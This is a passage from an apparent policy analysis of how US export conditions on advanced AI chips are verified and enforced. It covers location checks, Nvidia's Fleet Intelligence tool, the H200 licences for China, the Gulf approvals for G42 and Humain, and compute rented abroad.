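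Location is the most promising export condition to check. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and it answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 600 km from Singapore, which rules out mainland China. A fast reply can therefore confirm that a chip is in an approved area. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds would not prove that the chip had left, because it could be up to 6,000 km away, in Beijing for example, or still in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. Researchers whom Ansari cites think that several dozen servers would be enough for a network to run these checks, and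 that setting it up and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to set up location verification for advanced chips and study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about possible diversion.

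By November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, along with two others on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include them in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence act, which it has done every year for half a century.

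Under the version of the bill that Eastland describes, an exported chip would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion. Commerce would decide in its rules which of these buyers have to accept, and how often. A distant server can test where a chip is at any moment by sending it a challenge, whereas an inventory is reliable only if the records and inspections behind it are.

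Nvidia and other companies had earlier argued, through an industry group, that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers can use the tool to show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

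Fleet Intelligence is a program that customers install on their servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that it collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also provide cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. It works without that proof on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so an auditor can put more trust in its reports about newer chips.

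Fleet Intelligence would have filled some of the gaps in the 1990s checks. Inspectors then saw a computer once, if at all, while the tool can report continuously on thousands of chips. It could also help BIS decide which sites to visit, such as those where a customer's chips have stopped reporting. But the 100,000 chips are poor evidence of how much smuggling it prevents, because until recently most customers could choose whether to install it, and those with something to hide had no reason to do so. It is also unclear who will see the results. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

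Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company counted all its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for suspected diversion. That count, even if perfect, would not show who Megaspeed's customers are.

Nvidia has also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. A seller can send engineers who know the equipment far better than the inspectors of the 1990s did, but it may lose a customer if they find a breach. It also has a strong means of enforcement, since it can refuse to supply more chips. Tom's Hardware describes an earlier, narrower version of the requirement, under which cloud companies in South-East Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Nvidia has not given a starting date for the wider requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now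 comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalty for ignoring the requirement either. Better detection will do little to deter customers who do not expect to lose their supply.

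## Licence conditions on AI chips for China

In 2025 and 2026 the US government twice agreed to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China on conditions. The first agreement covered the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier export rules, and the second the much faster H200. BIS approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to Chinese companies, but few seem to have reached mainland China, so inspectors would have few to check. The main obstacle was probably the Chinese government rather than the American conditions.

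### The 15% share of H20 sales

The US began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. That summer, US officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales. In August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring this, according to VectorShift. BIS's January 2026 rule, which covers the H20 and faster chips, does not require a revenue share either. So nothing public set out when Nvidia had to pay or what would happen if it didn't.

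Nvidia had little H20 revenue to share. It shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The Chinese government then told local companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips over security concerns, and about 700,000 H20s sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. By November, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales (Game Industry Library, 2025). A 15% share would be $7.5 million, and it is unclear whether the US government received even that.

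### A 25% tariff on the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, and that the United States would receive 25%. Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* explains that officials turned the payment into an import tariff because American law bars taxes on exports. Before sending the chips to China, Nvidia has to bring them from Taiwan into the United States for inspection, and it owes the tariff when they arrive there.

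This made the government much more certain to be paid than it had been with the H20, because the tariff is due before the chips leave for China. In a filing that August, Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in the sales it is supposed to police. If customs values the chips at their sale price, refusing a licence for $1 billion of chips costs the Treasury $250 million. That is a small sum for the Treasury, but the exporter loses the other $750 million and has good reason to lobby for the sale. In January, while officials were writing the export terms, Nvidia's general counsel told them that Trump wanted the process to go fast, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

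### What the exporter has to certify

The January rule offers case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The rule applies only to direct exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still applies a presumption of denial if a Chinese buyer wants to pass its chips to another firm in China.

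| Requirement | Who vouches for it | Who can check it | If it proves false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No US customer waits longer for any of the exporter's advanced chips, and no factory capacity moves away from US customers | Exporter, with supporting data | BIS, from the exporter's data | Exporter may not fill the Chinese order; BIS can revoke the licence |
| China and Macau get at most half the computing power that US customers have received from the same chip | Exporter, with sales figures | BIS, from those figures | BIS can refuse or revoke a licence, but chips already in China stay there |
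| The chip is no more powerful than the application says | Exporter, then an independent laboratory | The laboratory, on a sample | The chips cannot leave without the laboratory's certificate |
| No military, weapons-related or Entity List user, on site or remotely | Exporter | US agencies before approval; BIS afterwards, if China admits its officers | BIS can revoke the licence or fine the exporter, but the buyer keeps the chips |
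| The buyer screens its customers, guards its site and names remote users from China, Russia and six other places | Exporter, from what the buyer reports | BIS, mostly on paper | As above |
| A buyer that rents out computing power keeps models trained on the chips from barred or undisclosed users | Exporter, through the buyer if necessary | BIS, with little independent evidence | As above |

BIS promises in the rule to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but doesn't say which parts or how often. The rule sets no special penalty for a false certification, so BIS would have to use its general powers to revoke licences and impose fines. An exporter that neither provides a certification nor commits to providing one before export remains subject to the presumption of refusal.

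The laboratory test is the strictest requirement. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses a representative sample from each batch and confirms the chip's TPP, its memory bandwidth, the amount of memory in its package and the speed of its connections to other chips. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters using it must then find another before they can return to case-by-case review. BIS described the test in a press release as verifying "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to check only technical capabilities and functions. The most independent check is therefore on the chip itself, and evidence about its users comes mainly from the buyer.

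#### Supply for American customers

As soon as BIS published the rule, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, pressed the agency to enforce the supply requirement. He argued that the shortage of memory chips had to limit the number of licences, according to Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

The requirement is broad because it covers delays to any of the exporter's advanced chips. Nvidia told investors in August that it faced supply constraints as it shipped its newer Blackwell and Rubin systems. Selling existing H200s would not delay orders for those systems, but making more H200s might take memory and factory space from them. Nvidia had planned to sell existing stock first and then add production, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). BIS would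 need to compare Nvidia's order book with its suppliers' production plans to find out whether the exports delayed other customers' orders. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments in the first half of its 2027 financial year, which suggests that it had too many H200s by then.

#### The volume cap

The exporter works out the 50% cap separately for each chip, counting every unit shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts the cap for the H200 at 890,000 chips, which implies US shipments of about 1.78 million. It calculates that exports on that scale would raise China's total computing power in 2026 by over 250% compared with what it would otherwise have been. The cap therefore keeps China behind the United States in H200s, but it is loose enough to greatly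 expand what Chinese developers can do.

#### Models trained on the chips

A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company from publishing those weights for anyone to download. Alibaba, a cloud company, has published the weights of many of its Qwen models. If it trained the next one on H200s and released it, outsiders would see the release but could not tell from the weights which chips Alibaba had used.

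### 879,868 chips approved

Export licences are normally confidential. In December 2025, two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, asked for details of each H200 approval within 48 hours (Reuters, *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses*, 2025). Records became public only on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released them under a power in the Export Control Reform Act.

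Nvidia and AMD had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December and May, and by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them (26%) across 21 applications. BIS had not necessarily refused the rest, since some applications may still have been pending. A BIS spokesperson said the agency had given Congress details of both approved and rejected applications.

Nvidia accounted for nearly 580,000 of the approved chips, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, which cites The Washington Post. That is well within IAPS's estimate of the H200 cap and leaves about 300,000 chips for AMD. To export that many MI325Xs within the cap, AMD would need to have shipped at least 600,000 to American customers, and the released totals do not show whether it had.

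#### Companies on the Pentagon's list

BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of all the chips approved. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

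The 31% doesn't show that BIS broke its own rule. The rule bars companies on the Entity List and military end users as the export regulations define them. It doesn't mention the Pentagon's list, so being on that list doesn't by itself disqualify a company. The committee also compared approvals from before mid-May with the list as it stood in November, and some of the four companies may have been added to it only after BIS approved their chips. Still, the Pentagon's view that a company helps the Chinese military is a good reason to examine its application closely, and the released figures don't show how closely BIS did so.

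#### Possible front companies

Some smaller companies raise more direct doubts about the screening. Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies as firms that might install the chips in data centres. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that Mast called both "fake companies" and that New York Times reporters visited their offices and found them empty. The applications also named Aivres Systems, a subsidiary of a Chinese firm under US sanctions.

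Accounts differ on whether BIS approved sales involving the two suspected fronts. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* reports that Mast said it did, while other reports quote Mast as saying only that such approvals would be a tremendous concern. In April, Nvidia had also applied to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a company with ties to Megaspeed, the Singapore firm suspected of diversion. Nvidia says it did not ship any H200s to that company and will not.

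According to the committee, every Nvidia and AMD application stated that the risk of diversion was low. Officials therefore cannot use that statement to tell safe buyers from risky ones. If the two firms are fronts, Nvidia also vouched for front companies, knowingly or not.

#### What each side made of the records

Commerce defended its H200 licensing by saying that it was based on the January rule, which imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants (Goel, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). Commerce also said that several agencies take part in each decision. Nvidia said that the review had taken more than half a year, that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that all its shipments were legal.

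Mast had been more confident in the rule in January. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* reports that he answered Democrats at a hearing that month by pointing to the rule's ban on military users and its controls on remote access. Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted even then that the administration would choose the right customers. In November he supported releasing the records and said BIS had "failed to enforce the rules".

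The records give reason to think, more narrowly, that BIS or the exporters screened some buyers and installers poorly. But a company that has received no chips cannot have misused them. BIS can also approve an application before the laboratory tests the chips if the exporter commits to supplying the certificate before export, so an approved chip may not yet have met even the conditions that apply before delivery.

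### Few chips delivered

Nvidia hoped to make its first H200 deliveries by mid-February 2026, starting with 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock. On 24 February the head of export enforcement at the US Commerce Department told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the chips, but none had received any. In July another Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India.

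Nvidia's accounts fit this timeline. In the quarter that ended on 26 July, Nvidia earned less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $890 million, from shipping Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China. Those sales grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this figure covers all licensed Hopper products and may include chips other than the H200.

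On 17 November Colette Kress, who had just become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. BIS had announced its new rule on remote access the day before, but Nvidia did not mention a revoked licence or a breach, so there is no basis for counting the halt as enforcement.

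The revenue gives a rough idea of how many chips Nvidia delivered. If each sold for $34,000, the launch price of the similar H100, Nvidia would have delivered fewer than 100,000 over the two quarters, about a sixth of the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a source who said that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, which is consistent with this estimate.

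In the same report, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. At $34,000 each, they would be worth about $20 billion, six times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in those two quarters. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips would have needed licences to get there, but BIS had approved only 580,000 Nvidia chips by May. BIS may have approved more later, and Nvidia may not have booked all the chips as sales. The chips may also have come through unlicensed sellers, or the two sources may be wrong. BIS should be able to find out, because Nvidia has to give it a laboratory certificate for every licensed shipment.

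### China's own limits on purchases

Nvidia blames the Chinese government for the low sales. It said in its August filing that the United States had licensed small numbers of H200s for particular customers, but that China restricted the sales and Nvidia could not sell all the chips it had licences for. In January, a day after BIS announced its rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were telling agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials also told technology companies not to buy them unless absolutely necessary. By July, according to The Information, the government was ready to let companies buy a limited number for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted them to run the models on Chinese chips.

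Chinese companies would have bought more if they could have. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia product allowed under the export rules.

American licensing may explain some of the delay before May, given how long Nvidia says the review took, but it cannot explain why ten companies with permission to buy had received nothing by then, or why Nvidia later shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed. Similarly, Nvidia had H20 chips ready and some licences to sell them, but sold very few after China objected. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought that China had largely refused delivery of the H200s even before Nvidia stopped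 shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

However, the American conditions may have contributed to China's reluctance. Dhar writes that the Chinese government was eager to promote its own technology and was also wary of the arrangement, under which every chip passed through the United States for a security check. China had earlier objected to the H20 on security grounds, at a time when reports suggested that the United States was adding tracking devices to AI hardware bound for China. Such devices could give Beijing a reason to keep the chips out, even though they would help BIS enforce a licence.

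### Compliance after delivery

Nobody has published evidence on whether the companies that received H200s are complying with the licence conditions. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the House committee in January that the ban on military use would be very difficult, "if not impossible, to enforce". IAPS also concluded that the United States could not feasibly control who used the chips or what for. Huang had argued that there was little to enforce, because the Chinese military would avoid relying on American chips for security reasons. Even if that is true of weapons, it may not be true of an army laboratory that rents a few hundred chips to train a model.

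A cloud company such as Alibaba would be especially hard to check. BIS officers would need China's permission to visit, and they would have to rely on Alibaba's own records of who used the chips. The American licence would require Alibaba to turn away military customers in its own country and to name its remote users to the American government.

The high unofficial price also tempts buyers to resell their chips. A buyer could get $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, or more than $110,000 per chip with the rest of the server included. A large internet company short of computing power will probably keep its chips. A smaller buyer or a shell company might prefer the money, even though reselling the chips inside China without another licence would break the export rules.

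BIS also has little left to withhold. Since Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s, a company that already has 10,000 of them would currently lose nothing if BIS revoked its licence for the rest. BIS could still put the company on the Entity List, which would restrict its access to other American technology, including the less powerful Nvidia chips it can now buy easily.

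## Security and investment conditions on chips for the Gulf

China's government kept most of the licensed H200s out of the country, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia wanted as many American AI chips as they could get, which gave the US government more leverage over them. It wanted the UAE to invest in the United States and both countries to keep the chips out of Chinese hands. It reportedly held back the UAE's first licences until the country had made investment plans. The security conditions did not last long. In July 2026, nine weeks after the UAE announced its first delivery, BIS let the country's main AI company buy chips without a licence.

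### The May 2025 agreements

Just before President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Older rules still required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to the two countries, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes.

During the tour, the United States and the UAE agreed to build a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. According to Tom's Hardware, the UAE would invest a billion dollars in the United States for every billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The UAE had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The Cipher Brief reports that, according to the White House, the UAE committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion".

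Much of the concern about diversion centred on G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. According to a Financial Times report that Middle East Eye summarises, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached the Chinese company Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. G42 later promised to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

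### Licences held back

Two months after the tour, BIS had approved no chips for either country. Middle East Eye reported in July 2025, citing The Wall Street Journal, that officials feared China would gain access to the technology and were debating whether to sell to G42 at all. By October, the reported obstacle was that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its investments before he approved the licences. The delay frustrated both Nvidia's chief executive and some of Lutnick's colleagues.

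BIS then licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for projects in the UAE, but only for American customers such as Oracle, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). The approval came after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a similar amount in the United States, Arabian Business reports. Microsoft had received its own licences in September for GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time, which together had the computing power of 60,400 of its much older A100s.

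This is the clearest case in the Gulf of the US government withholding chips until a recipient acted. Lutnick reportedly wanted finalised investments but settled for plans. It is also unclear how much of the five-month delay was due to investment, because officials were worried about China during the same period. They may have licensed American companies first because those companies seemed less likely to let the chips be diverted.

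### The unpublished security requirements

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years.

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open. The department promised to monitor compliance continuously, but it has published neither the requirements nor any results. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that people familiar with the agreements told Bloomberg the agreements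 included terms against diversion, but would not describe the licence conditions.

Other accounts give a rough outline of the conditions. The law firm Morgan Lewis mentions requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion in earlier authorisations for Emirati companies (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). Just Security adds that the licences limited China's remote access to data centres in the UAE. G42 planned to run its chips under its own compliance rules, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it said had approval under BIS guidelines (Khaleej Times, *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42*, 2025). Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

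None of this shows how often the companies had to report, who would inspect their sites or what would happen after a breach, so outsiders cannot even judge whether the conditions were clear enough to enforce.

The number of chips delivered is secret too. Humain received at least some in December 2025. The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced his country's first batch on 8 May 2026, almost six months after the approval, and said more were on the way (The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026)). He gave no figure. Only that first batch had reached G42 when the rules changed in July. Security checks may have slowed the deliveries, but so may the war with Iran, which had disrupted Gulf ports and led to missile and drone strikes on data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

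### Chips without a licence

BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine which exports need a licence. Until July 2026 the UAE was in two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July, moved the country to Country Group A:5, which contains some of America's closest partners. BIS still required a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE but exempted a list of approved recipients.

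| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | State-owned companies and contractors not covered |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
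| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Yes | They can ask to join the list and get a decision within 30 days |

Just Security argues that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions on its earlier shipments. The text of the rule supports this. G42's entry lists its name and the goods it may receive, but the address is blank. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips and no security standard for the buildings that house them. G42 does not have to report who uses the chips or admit inspectors.

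The rule does attach conditions to a different benefit, the Strategic Trade Authorization exemption, which some approved recipients can use to obtain military and other sensitive goods. The parties to those sales have to provide certifications and keep records. But G42 and Core42 are not eligible for the exemption, and approved recipients do not need it for AI chips.

#### The duties that remain

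Some general export rules still apply. Egan, Leiter and colleagues advise in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the supplier must check that the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 cannot simply pass its chips to an unlisted company. Licence requirements that depend on who will use a product and for what also remain in place after approval. According to Covington, a supplier still needs a licence if the chips are going to a company headquartered in China, or if it has reason to know that they will be used to train AI models for such a company for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

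These rules forbid certain transactions and often depend on what the supplier knows. A licence condition can require the buyer to produce evidence even when nobody suspects a breach. Suppose G42 rents 500 H100s to a Chinese retailer, which uses them to train a customer-service model. If a licence barred Chinese remote users, the rental would breach it, and a quarterly customer report might reveal this. Without such a licence, the rental is probably lawful, and the July rule does not require G42 to tell BIS about it.

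The status of the conditions on chips that G42 had already received is less clear. The July rule does not expressly cancel them, so they may still cover that first batch. G42 may also keep its own compliance system running. BIS considers an applicant's record and ability to comply, which gives G42 some reason to behave well before its approval expires.

### Reasons for the change

BIS explained the new status mainly by citing what the UAE had done for the United States. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner, a designation for close military cooperation, since September 2024. It also supported Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Jerusalem Post, Emirati officials made their case for chips directly to the White House after the operation began. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after receiving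 the same designation.

Investment was another reason. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release about the rule, notes that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its promise to match its own data-centre building with investment in American AI infrastructure. The rule itself includes praise for Emirati investment but does not make approved status depend on further spending.

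Most of these reasons explain why the United States wanted to reward the UAE and have little to do with whether the chips would be safe there. The two BIS gave that concern safety are that it regards the UAE as a regional leader in export controls and has an officer stationed there who works with local authorities to prevent diversion.

Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reports that the administration ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department. In a letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren called the UAE a leading hub for passing controlled technology on to China and the Middle East, and said it was the only country in group A:5 that belonged to none of the international agreements through which governments coordinate export controls. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments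 and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia.

Warren also noted that Emirati entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had reportedly invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, before the Commerce Department approved chips for G42. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a statement that Trump's children manage the president's assets in a trust and that "there are no conflicts of interest." The timing is grounds for suspicion, but nobody has shown that the investment led to the approval. The war and the UAE's other investments gave the administration separate reasons to approve the chips.

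BIS lifted the licence requirement for G42 without publishing any finding on whether the company had met its security requirements. By contrast, when the State Department waived Egypt's human-rights conditions in 2024, it had to acknowledge that Egypt had not fully met them.

### The November rule and Saudi Arabia

The July rule had a weak legal basis. As Covington explains, the licence requirement for sending the most powerful chips to the UAE relied on wording from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was refusing to enforce almost everywhere else. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and wrote a licence requirement that names the UAE into the regulations, again exempting deals that involve only approved recipients.

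G42 therefore kept its licence-free access. However, the November rule's worldwide limit on serving Chinese companies remotely should still apply to G42, because approval does not override restrictions of this kind. The limit restores some of the oversight that G42's exemption had removed, but the 500 chips in the retailer example would still fall below the threshold of about 760 H100s.

Saudi Arabia has no list of approved recipients. It remains one of the roughly 40 countries (The Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026) for which exporters already needed licences before November. In October, Humain and Nvidia announced plans to install about 27,000 chips, starting in the last quarter of 2026 (Hancock, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026). The 35,000 chips approved a year earlier might cover these, depending on how many Humain has already received. They would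 not cover the 500-megawatt data centre that Elon Musk announced with Humain in November 2025, which would need about 175,000 chips at 35,000 per 100 megawatts.

Humain must therefore keep applying for licences, and BIS can check its compliance each time. The United States has more control over Humain than over G42, although G42 is the company reported to have passed technology to Huawei. Saudi officials may conclude that they would gain more from lobbying for the UAE's status than from a good compliance record. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for a similar arrangement.

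### How the two kinds of condition fared

The investment condition was easier to enforce at first. Lutnick did not need an inspector in Abu Dhabi to see whether the UAE had presented plans, and he could withhold the licences until it did. A powerful official who wanted the money to arrive also backed the condition.

The UAE still has to carry out its investment plan, though, and neither government has published a running total of what the UAE has spent towards the pledge. Spending $1.4 trillion over ten years would mean an average of $140 billion a year. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) reports that the country has already invested $1 trillion in the United States, but it counts the $1.4 trillion as additional, so the $1 trillion does not measure progress on the pledge. Once chips are being shipped, the rest of the pledge becomes a continuing duty, about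 as hard to enforce as any other. Since July, Commerce has had no queue of G42 licence applications to hold up if the money is late.

Security conditions also seem to have had some effect before delivery. G42 promised to leave Huawei before Microsoft invested, and it had to wait longer for chips than American companies did. No public record shows whether, after delivery, BIS inspected the chips in either country, found a breach or imposed a penalty. There was little time to observe G42's compliance. If its first chips arrived around the time of the ambassador's announcement, it had them for about two months before it could buy more without a licence. Humain has had chips for a year, but outsiders know no more about its compliance than about G42's.

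The Gulf record therefore fits the view that conditions are easier to enforce before delivery, but it is a poor test of whether investment conditions work better than security conditions. The government demanded investment plans before delivery and had a strong financial interest in getting them. It then removed most of G42's continuing security duties before outsiders could see whether it would enforce them.

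### G42's April 2027 deadline

G42 still faces one unusual condition. In its introduction to the July rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. BIS did not define the phrase. G42 might need to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) suggests a third possibility, a separate board under US control for the most sensitive parts of the business. Export-control experts told the outlet they had never seen such a requirement.

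The binding text, however, does not mention becoming a US company. It provides only that the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 could therefore become American and still need BIS to act, or remain Emirati and obtain a renewal. The commerce secretary would decide on an application within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

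Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, and Bloomberg reported in September that the company had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all applicable requirements. American ownership would give US authorities more oversight of the company. It would also damage one of G42's main selling points, that governments can use its data centres without exposing their data to American law.

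The condition's meaning is still unclear, but automatic expiry helps the United States to enforce it. As with a stalled IMF programme, access ends unless an official acts to continue it. But letting access end would harm American interests. The United States has military bases in the UAE, which matter more since the Iran war began, and Emirati investors own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake, both shareholders in G42, would also want its supply to continue. According to EnterpriseAM, Washington may be keeping the deadline so that it can withdraw if problems arise, or bargain for more investment or a stake in G42.

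In the meantime, G42 can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it. If its approval lapses in April, it will keep all the chips delivered by then.

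## Rented computing power and the response to suspected breaches

Conditions on who may buy a chip, or where the chip must stay, do not prevent a company from renting chips in a data centre to train an AI model. For about three years American rules kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese buyers, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. BIS closed much of this gap in November 2026. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba and that US officials had been investigating since 2024.

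### Using a chip without having it

Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 and rented 600 of them to a developer in Shenzhen. An inspector or a location check would have found all 2,000 where they should be, because the rented chips never left their racks. The developer could have trained the same model if the company had shipped it the 600 chips instead, but that would have been diversion, and the same checks would have had a good chance of catching it.

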